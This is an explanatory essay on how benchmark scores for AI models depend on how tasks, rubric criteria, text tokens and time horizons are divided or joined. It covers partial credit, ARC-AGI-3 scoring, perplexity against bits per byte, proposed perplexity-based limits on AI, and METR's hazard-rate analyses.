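| 33 / 67 | 64.7 | 59.3 | 5.3 |
| Knowledge only | 58 | 50 | 8 |

The gap between the two models is always eight points times the weight of knowledge. The third row shows the macro-average if the builders had divided the knowledge questions into two subjects and the models had scored the same on both. The micro-average and the macro-average agree on the published score because the halves are equally large, but the even split is still a choice of weighting, and the four-point lead depends on it. Reweighting the halves can change the size of the gap but can't put GPT-6 Astra first, because it isn't ahead on either half.

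### Partial credit and all-pass scoring

With partial credit, a model's score on a task is the share of the task's criteria that it meets. A model that meets three of four criteria gets 75%. If the tester splits the failed criterion into three and the model fails all of them, its score falls to three out of six, or 50%. If the tester instead splits one of the met criteria into three and the model meets all of them, its score rises to five out of six, or 83%.

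All-pass scoring gives credit only if the model meets every criterion, so this model gets 0 in all these cases. Splitting B into B₁ and B₂ doesn't change the score if B means the same as B₁ and B₂ together, because "A and B" is then true in the same cases as "A and B₁ and B₂".

When criteria have equal weights, partial credit also lets trivial ones outweigh important ones. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, a wrong answer to a question about the capital of France scores higher than a correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing line. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this danger by the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. With four equal criteria, that share is 75%. If the rubric's writer splits each of the other three into three,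 the share rises to 90%, which makes the core criterion nearly irrelevant even though nobody decided that it should be.

Fixing the weights first solves that problem, but it doesn't make partial credit fully invariant. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) shows why with an experiment on HealthBench Professional, which tests models on 525 medical conversations using criteria written by physicians. Some criteria bundle several requirements, using the phrases "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini replaced each bundle worth P points with N separate criteria worth P/N points each, and had the same grader mark the same answers again.

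Splitting the bundles changed the scores even though each bundle's total weight stayed the same. Splitting the "all of" bundles raised scores by 18.9 points on the conversations that contained one, because answers could now earn partial credit. Splitting the "at least one of" bundles lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, because an answer that met one of three alternatives now got a third of the credit instead of all of it. A stricter or more lenient grader would have moved scores in the same direction for both kinds of bundle, so the opposite changes are strong evidence that the structure of the rubric was the cause.

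Dividing a part's weight among its pieces therefore preserves the score only if the part was originally scored as an average of those pieces. An "all of" criterion is not scored this way, because it gives credit only if every piece is met, as all-pass scoring does for a whole task. All-pass scoring is invariant only to splitting "all of" criteria. If a tester splits an "at least one of" criterion, a response that meets only one of the alternatives goes from passing to failing.

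When Dixit and Hosseini split all the bundles, the scores of six models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another, but the models' ranking did not change under either. On MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one of" bundles are penalties, most scores rose, and the ranking again did not change. In these tests, the strongest version of invariance failed but the weakest held. Six models is a small sample, though, and the score of a model trained on the rubric's format might change differently from the others.

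Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark builders to write bundled requirements as separate items. This is good advice for most "all of" lists, but not for real alternatives.

If calling an ambulance and going straight to hospital are equally good advice, a response that recommends either one deserves full marks. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a bundle may be what the physician intended.

It is less clear how much the arrangement of criteria affects the quality of grading. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues that equal weights give repeated credit where criteria overlap. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared flat lists with trees, using the same criteria and the same verdict on each criterion, and found no consistent improvement from either. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how they are added up. This finding concerns average quality, so a particular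 way of splitting the criteria could still change a particular score.

### All-pass scoring one level up

Dividing a task's criteria more finely doesn't change its all-pass score, but dividing the task itself can change the suite's score. Suppose a suite has two tasks with four criteria each, and a model meets three criteria on the first task and all four on the second. If the tester splits the first task into two tasks with two criteria each, the model passes one of them and fails the other.

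| Scoring | Before the cut | After, all tasks equal | After, with the first task's weight shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-pass | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Partial credit | 87.5% | 83.3% | 87.5% |

Sharing the weight restores the original score under partial credit, but under all-pass scoring it doesn't.

The effect can be large when tasks have many criteria. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, tests models on questions about long professional documents such as leases and insurance policies. Artificial Analysis runs a version with 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would pass about 0.9^12.75 ≈ 26% of tasks with the average number of criteria. If each of those tasks were split in half, it would pass about 51%. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true effect would be smaller, but an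 all-pass rate still means little without knowing how many criteria each task has.

The invariance within a task also requires a grader that makes no mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of met criteria, a perfect answer passes a four-criterion task 92% of the time and a 13-criterion task only 77% of the time. The grader that Starace and colleagues chose for PaperBench agreed with human experts on 83% of leaves, so all-pass scoring over hundreds of leaves would mostly have measured the grader's errors.

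Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, nevertheless rank models by the all-pass rate and keep the average share of criteria met for closer analysis, because they want to know what users can rely on a model to get right every time. An answer about an insurance claim may be correct in nearly every detail and still be useless because it overlooks the one exclusion that applies. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar benchmark for spreadsheets, uses the same two measures.

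The strict pass rate shows less detail among weak models. In July 2026, three of the 17 models that Garre and colleagues tested had a pass rate of 2%, so the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish them. *Occamy-1.0* reports both measures on another benchmark because the strict one hides most of the progress between successive versions of a model in training. Publishing both takes almost no extra work, since they use the same verdicts.

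### Benchmarks that combine the two rules

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out office workflows across several applications, such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. It gives no partial credit, on the grounds that businesses don't want half-finished workflows. The version in the Artificial Analysis index does give partial credit. It divides each task's checks into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and which the agent must not break. A task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives achieved.

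The builders can split a guardrail into several without changing the score, but splitting an objective can change it. Shepard and Salimans report that agents often handle only some of the entries in a list. Suppose a task is to answer 12 emails and post a summary, and an agent answers nine and posts the summary. If the emails count as one objective, the agent completes one of two objectives and scores 50%. If each email counts separately, it completes 10 of 13 and scores 77%.

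The percentage excludes guardrails. If they counted as ordinary criteria, an agent that did nothing would get 70% on a task with three objectives and seven guardrails, and the builders could raise that score by listing more things the agent shouldn't do.

FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real software projects, also combines the two rules. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version, defines a blocker as a fault that would make a project's maintainer refuse the change. An attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero, and the others get a weighted score across the rubric. This seems to match how people judge such work better than either rule alone, because only some faults are disqualifying. Splitting a blocking check doesn't change which attempts score zero. But the builders have to decide which checks are blocking, and reclassifying a single check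 can change a high score to zero.

In ARC-AGI-3, the parts are levels of a game. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for a completed level depends on how many actions the agent needed compared with a typical successful human player:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

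Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level scores 25% for that level, and no level score can exceed 115%. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent can't make up for missing levels by playing the others very efficiently. The final score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

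Each game therefore counts equally, however many levels it has. The 25 public games have between six and ten levels each, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. But a game's score depends on where its levels begin and end. Suppose an agent plays the first five levels of a six-level game as efficiently as the human and fails the last. It gets 15/21, or 71%. If the designers had divided the last level into two, and the agent failed both, it would get 15/28, or 54%. If they had divided the first level instead, it would get 21/28, or 75%.

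Dividing a level can also change an agent's score when the ratio of human to agent actions is squared. If a human needs 20 actions for a level and an agent needs 40, the agent gets 25%. Splitting the level into halves that each take the human 10 actions can raise that score. If the agent needs 10 actions for one half and 30 for the other, it gets 100% and 11%, which average 56%.

The ARC Prize Foundation scores levels separately because long levels would otherwise outweigh short ones. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. The foundation gives later levels more weight because they require players to combine what they learned earlier, while the first level is a tutorial that an agent may complete by luck.

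The case for requiring split invariance is also weaker here than for a rubric. PaperBench's agents never see the rubric, so dividing a criterion can't affect what they do, but a level boundary is part of the game, and moving it may change how people and agents play. The weights are harder to defend because they depend only on a level's position. The last level counts for 29% of the score in a six-level game but 18% in a ten-level game, even if the two levels are equally difficult.

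## Cutting a text into tokens: log loss and perplexity

Moving a level boundary in ARC-AGI-3 can change an agent's score even if the agent plays exactly as before. A tester can also choose where to cut a text, dividing it into words, syllables or single characters, but the total log loss does not depend on the cuts. Developers use this score to track how well their models predict text.

### The probability of a whole text

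A language model handles text in tokens, which are pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program that cuts the text, called a tokeniser, differs between developers. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". By the chain rule of probability, these probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole text:

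P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log P(text) = −log P(t₁) − log P(t₂ | t₁) − log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) − …

The right side is the total log loss over the tokens, but the left side contains no tokens, so the total depends only on the probability of the whole text. Suppose a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/8. If the tokeniser cut the word into "choco" and "late", and the model gave them 1/4 and 1/2, the word would still have a probability of 1/8. Using base-2 logarithms, the loss is 3 bits with one token and 2 + 1 bits with two.

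A compression program that used the model's predictions could store the text in about that many bits. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

### Why it has to be a logarithm

Suppose a tester wants a penalty L(p) that depends only on the probability p of the piece that actually occurred, changes continuously with p, and gives the same total however the text is cut. A piece with probability p × q may fall into two pieces with probabilities p and q, so

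L(p × q) = L(p) + L(q)

Now write each probability as e^(−x), with x ≥ 0, and define g(x) = L(e^(−x)). Multiplying probabilities adds their exponents, so

g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y)

Repeating this n times gives g(nx) = n × g(x). It follows that g(1/n) = g(1)/n, and that g(m/n) = (m/n) × g(1) for every fraction m/n. Fractions come as close as we like to any number, and g is continuous, so g(x) = x × g(1) everywhere. With c = g(1), this means

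L(p) = −c × ln p

The logarithm is therefore the only choice, and c just sets the unit. The unit is nats when c = 1 and bits when c = 1/ln 2.

Accuracy and the Brier score fail the requirement. Accuracy is the share of pieces for which the model's most probable guess was right. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each possible outcome's probability and its actual value (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). For example, a text might have two letters, each with two possibilities. Model A gives the right letter a probability of 0.6 both times, and its probabilities for the second letter don't depend on the first. Model B gives the right letter a probability of 1 the first time and 0.45 the second.

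| Measure | A, two pieces | A, one piece | B, two pieces | B, one piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total log loss (bits) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Total Brier score | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Lower is better in the first two rows. B has the better Brier score when the text is split into two tokens, but A does when it is treated as one. B's accuracy falls from 50% to zero when the letters are joined.

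B has the lower log loss under both cuts, although A guessed both letters correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that log loss and accuracy can disagree in this way. A more confident model needs a matching rise in accuracy to score better, but the more accurate model doesn't always score better. Log loss is the right metric for text because nothing in a text determines where one piece ends. Exam questions come as whole units, so this argument is no reason to stop scoring them by accuracy.

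### How perplexity loses the invariance

The total log loss grows with the length of the text, so developers usually report an average. Perplexity is the most common form:

perplexity = 2^(total bits / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. But the number of tokens depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two models with different tokenisers both have a total loss of 100 bits on the same 200-byte text.

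| Tokens | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 4 | 16 | 0.5 |

The two models predict the text equally well, but one has four times the perplexity of the other. The last column corrects this by dividing the total by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte. The tokeniser can't change the number of bytes, so the denominator is the same for every model, just as dividing a subject can't change its weight if the weight is fixed first.

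Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, usually in nats, without the final exponentiation. It has the same fault, but a developer can correct it by publishing one more number:

bits per byte = log-perplexity in nats / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Real tokenisers differ greatly. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* counts the tokens in a TypeScript file of 2,888 characters. OpenAI's tokeniser for its GPT-5.x models produces 681 tokens, an older tokeniser for Anthropic's Claude models produces 898, and Claude's newest one produces 1,178. If three models with these tokenisers each had a total loss of 600 nats on the file, their log-perplexities would be 0.88, 0.67 and 0.51, but all three would have 0.30 bits per character. This is only one file, and the gap is especially wide for TypeScript. For English prose, Playcode puts the ratio between Claude's newest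 tokeniser and OpenAI's at about 1.4 instead of 1.73.

### One string, several tokenisations

Bits per byte, as normally measured, still depends slightly on how the text is split into tokens. A model that has a token for "chocolate" usually also has tokens for "choco", "late" and the single letters, so it can produce the word in several ways, and the word's probability is the sum of their probabilities. Testers normally score only the tokeniser's default split, which overstates the loss. If the default split has a probability of 0.20 and the others together have 0.05, the measured loss is 2.32 bits, but the true loss is 2 bits.

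Adding up the probabilities of all tokenisations is rarely practical, because a string of 20 characters has 19 places to cut and therefore up to 2¹⁹ = 524,288 tokenisations. The error from scoring only the default one is probably small in most cases, because developers normally train a model on default tokenisations and it tends to give others little probability. But the error can differ between tokenisers, so a very small difference in bits per byte doesn't prove that one model predicts better.

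### What bits per byte leaves open

The tester still has to choose the text. Suppose model A needs 0.3 bits per byte on program code and 0.8 on prose, while model B needs 0.4 and 0.6. On a collection with 80% code, A wins by 0.40 to 0.44. On an even mixture, B wins by 0.50 to 0.55. This is the same problem as weighting subjects, except that the weights depend on the number of bytes instead of the number of questions.

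In practice, the choice may matter less than this example suggests. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured models with downloadable weights on three mixtures of text, made up of web pages, code and miscellaneous material respectively. The models' results on the three mixtures correlated strongly, though results on individual data sets sometimes agreed less. The text also has to be new to the models, since a model may have memorised its training text. Ivanov used only text from after every model's knowledge cutoff.

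Duplicates affect the average in two ways. A licence notice at the top of 500 files counts 500 times. If two copies fit in the model's context, the model can also predict the second by copying the first. A 200-byte passage might take 100 bits to encode the first time and 5 bits the second, so repeating it lowers the average from 0.5 to 105/400 ≈ 0.26 bits per byte, although the model itself is no better.

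The result also depends on the context length, which is how much earlier text the model can use. The chain rule requires each token's probability to be conditioned on all the text before it. If the tester feeds in a long file in separate chunks, the model predicts the start of each chunk without the earlier text, and a function name that would have added 2 bits to the loss may add 12. The invariance to how text is cut into tokens doesn't extend to cuts that remove context. If the aim is to compare only models' skill at prediction, they should all get the same context length. If the tester also wants to measure how well models use long documents, each model should get as much context as it can use.

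Training after pretraining causes a harder problem. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. A tester can still calculate the model's log loss afterwards, but it has a different meaning. The model may have learnt to favour one good way of writing a function, so it has a high loss whenever a programmer chose another. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of a text would be a sum over every chain of reasoning that might have come first. Comparisons therefore usually use the base model, from before reinforcement learning.

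### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

These details became relevant to policy in November 2026, when Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models and proposed it as a measure for comparing developers. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they back perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" but do not say where the first limit should be.

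OpenAI's test text is a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to resolve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is smaller than the 0.37 gap between the newest Claude tokeniser and OpenAI's in the example above, so a limit of 0.70 per token would allow very different abilities at different companies.

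Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models would look closer to any such limit simply because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Three OpenAI employees replied that this was not yet a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference is easy. The adjustment is easy as long as each company publishes its bytes per token or reports bits per byte.

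The adjustment also matters when comparing OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which increased the number of possible tokens from about 100,000 to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so the loss per token is higher. Without a correction, the figures would therefore understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

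METR used OpenAI's figures to measure the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the unconverted log-perplexities. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI had used one tokeniser throughout, measuring loss per byte instead of per token would change both slopes but not their ratio.

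A change of tokeniser during 2026 could distort that factor. The new tokeniser would have to make 19% more tokens from the same code to produce a fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 without any better prediction. Anthropic's last change added 31% on Playcode's file, so an increase of that size is possible in principle. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact, though OpenAI has acknowledged that its test text is small. The new mathematical results also count against this explanation, because dividing by a larger number of tokens wouldn't help a model prove theorems.

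In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so the two companies' numbers are not directly comparable. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan suggests comparing only the slopes. But slopes also depend on the denominator. If both companies average over tokens and one has 1.73 times as many for the same amount of text, the same improvement in total loss gives it a slope 58% as steep.

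Kaplan's main objection is that the loss doesn't register reinforcement learning. Anthropic's internal capability index combines evidence about what the finished models can do, and it often disagrees with the loss:

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but a lower index than o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason. Ivanov estimates how much improvement the loss doesn't measure in 19 open-weight reasoning models, using log-perplexities corrected for the tokeniser. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at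 most halve the speed of progress. A strict limit might achieve less, because companies would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be a more dangerous way to improve models.

Kaplan also warns that changes in training or in the test's format can change the measured loss. Under a limit based on loss, a developer would benefit from a worse loss, which the logarithm makes easy to produce. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite even though it could be arbitrarily capable. Its bits per byte would also be infinite.

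Kaplan raises the idea of evaluators working inside the companies. These evaluators could run every base model on the same secret text with the same context length and report bits per byte. That would make the losses comparable and make it easy to catch a model that avoids Z. The evaluators would still need to test the finished models separately, since o1 and GPT-4o would get the same result on the base-model test.

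## Joining short tasks into long ones: time horizons

The total log loss of a text doesn't depend on where a tester cuts it. Similarly, the estimate of an agent's ability shouldn't change when a tester joins several unrelated short jobs into one long task. This matters most for METR's time horizon, which rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

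METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, for most tasks it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the others, it relies on estimates. The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR summarises the results with a curve:

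S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task and S(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes it. METR fits h and β separately for each agent, choosing the values with the smallest total log loss on the actual passes and failures, after weighting the tasks by family size. At t = h the fraction t/h is 1, so S(h) = 1/2, and h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives

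80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In the original study by Kwa and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar horizons, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. With the same h but β = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only 6 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours.

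### The joining equation

Suppose that a long task consists of two jobs that take a person t₁ and t₂ minutes. The agent has to complete both, and the result of one doesn't affect its chances on the other. If a single curve S applies to all tasks, then

S(t₁ + t₂) = S(t₁) × S(t₂)

This is almost the same equation as the one that forced the penalty for text to be a logarithm. Define G(t) = −ln S(t), so that products turn into sums:

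G(t₁ + t₂) = G(t₁) + G(t₂)

The earlier argument then applies unchanged. If S is continuous, G(t) has to be proportional to t. Calling the constant λ, we get

S(t) = e^(−λt)

So only exponential decay satisfies the joining equation. The constant λ is the hazard, the rate per human minute at which the agent fails, provided it hasn't failed yet. Such an agent has a half-life of h = ln 2 / λ. Its chance of success is 50% at h, 25% at 2h and 12.5% at 3h.

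No choice of β makes METR's curve exponential. The table shows the chance of success it predicts for an hour of work when h is 60 minutes. The last two columns give the product of the chances for the separate parts.

| Curve | One 60-minute task | Two 30-minute tasks | Sixty 1-minute tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's, β = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| METR's, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| METR's, β = 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
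| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row is realistic. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

The choice of curve can also change the horizon. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes completes 84% of 15-minute tasks and 71% of 30-minute tasks, and the METR curve through those two points has a 50% horizon of 65 minutes. If the tester joins the tasks in groups of eight, so that they last two and four hours, the agent completes 25% and 6.25% of them. The curve through these points has a 50% horizon of 75 minutes, even though the agent has not improved.

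METR's suite should contain few long tasks made by joining short ones, because METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that doesn't split trivially into independent parts. By this definition, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. METR's example of a real long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

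### Does an agent have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed that agents' success rates decay roughly exponentially with task length. Ord asked how an agent could manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour task that is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. This can happen if the hazard is constant, because an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

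The proposal fits a simple account of failure in which a long task has many steps and a mistake at any of them usually ruins the attempt, because the agent seldom recovers. Under the proposal, the way work is divided into tasks also doesn't matter. An agent has the same chance of completing an hour of work whether it is one task, six ten-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks.

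Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord asked for a formal comparison. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. The measured 80% ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People seemed to do better than a constant hazard would allow. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%.

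Gus Hamilton supplied a more formal comparison in January 2026, using the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, which makes the curve exponential. It falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every agent. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. The values of k clustered around 0.6 for agents, and k was about 0.37 for people.

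For an agent with k = 0.6, doubling the length of a task at the 50% horizon lowers its chance of success to 35%, instead of the 25% that the joining equation requires. With k = 0.37, the value for humans, the chance is 41%. The difference is larger for very short tasks. If the joining equation held, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, it would be that reliable only on tasks of up to about 3 seconds.

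Hamilton's data were not enough to determine whether the Weibull curve or METR's is right. METR's curve fitted slightly better, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as METR's. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and hardly any of the data are relevant to estimating the horizon at that level.

### How unequal tasks imitate a falling hazard

A falling hazard would suggest that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Hamilton's curves can't support this conclusion, because they average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, half are hard, and each has a constant hazard. Then each row for a single kind of task in the table below obeys the joining equation exactly.

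| Chance of success | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Hard tasks | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Exponential through 0.50 at 60 minutes | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The average success rate falls too slowly to be exponential. At 120 minutes, nearly all the remaining successes come from easy tasks, which have a low hazard at every length. The hazard therefore appears to fall with time, even though it doesn't fall for any individual task.

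METR's curve with β = 1 can arise in exactly this way. If the hazard λ varies between tasks with the density h × e^(−hλ), the average chance of success at length t is

∫ h e^(−hλ) × e^(−λt) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Zhao proves that every METR curve with β up to 1 and every Weibull curve with k up to 1 is some mixture of constant hazards. In a simulation with constant hazards and unequal tasks, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than the typical value for real agents. The same curves are compatible with a hazard that rises within every task. Ord mentioned the averaging problem in a 2025 footnote, but the later article does not return to it.

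METR's tasks differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If these tasks were equally hard, GPT-5 would have mixed results on nearly all of them.

Repeated attempts at the same task can partly distinguish between the two explanations. Under a constant hazard, the chance of passing the same task twice is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ × 2t), which is also the chance of passing a task twice as long and equally hard per minute. This form of the joining equation still holds after averaging over tasks, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the table, the average chance of passing a 60-minute task twice is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, the same as the average chance of passing a 120-minute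 task once.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, no version of the main analysis gave significant evidence of a falling hazard. For the ten leading models on the current suite, the chance of passing a task twice typically matched the success rate on tasks about 1.4 times as long. Success therefore falls faster with length than it would under a constant hazard, as if the hazard were rising. The difference was significant for nine of the ten models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, so the result is fragile. Agents may become more likely to fail as they go on, or longer tasks may be harder from the start, and METR's data can't separate these two explanations.

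### Do the first steps stay equally hard?

The joining equation assumes that the first half of a long task is as easy as it would be alone. To test this, Zhao ran four experiments and fixed the main analyses in advance. The task was a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists. It multiplied the number by the first entry of one list and added the first entry of the other, then repeated this on the result with each next pair of entries. It had to report every intermediate value. The first half of each long chain was identical to the short chain, so Zhao could compare accuracy on the same steps.

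Each experiment used 100 new chains, and the model attempted each chain eight times at each length. In the pilot, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48.

| Experiment | Model | Steps | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 points |
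| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points |

With the recommended settings, most of the drop in Qwen3-8B's performance came late in the first half. Among attempts that reached steps 19 to 24, the model failed on those steps 1.8% of the time when the chain ended there and 13.4% of the time when it continued.

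Longer lists were the largest cause of the fall. Zhao asked the model for 24 values in two conditions, one with the lists for 24 steps and one with the lists for 48. The longer lists alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more values from the same lists made little difference. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the fall, and asking for more values also had a clear effect.

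Performance was even worse in the second half of the chain. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B's success rate on all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below the square of its success rate on the first 24. But when Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate fell back to about that of a short chain.

The experiments tested two small models on an artificial task with no tools or planning, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about METR's agents. A software agent working on a large project may learn things in the first hour that make the second hour easier. But the experiments do refute the general assumption that a piece of work stays equally hard when it becomes part of a longer task.

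So the joining equation is a reasonable requirement for jobs that the agent does in separate sessions, with nothing carried over between them, but not for every long task. An agent that completes half of a set of 12-hour tasks has a 25% chance of completing both of two tasks that a tester picks independently from that set. METR's curve with β = 0.6 gives 40% for a single 24-hour task. Both figures can be right because they describe different work, but a company that used the 40% figure to plan a batch of unrelated jobs would be too optimistic.

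The longer tasks in METR's suite don't behave like shorter ones joined together. If a 30-minute task were ten independent 3-minute tasks, an agent with a 90% chance on each would complete the whole task only 35% of the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced METR's assumption about how difficulty depends on human time with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

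To test how far real tasks can be joined, Zhao suggests building some tasks at two lengths with the same opening and recording whether each attempt is still correct at a checkpoint chosen beforehand. This would take little extra work for benchmarks that already repeat their runs.

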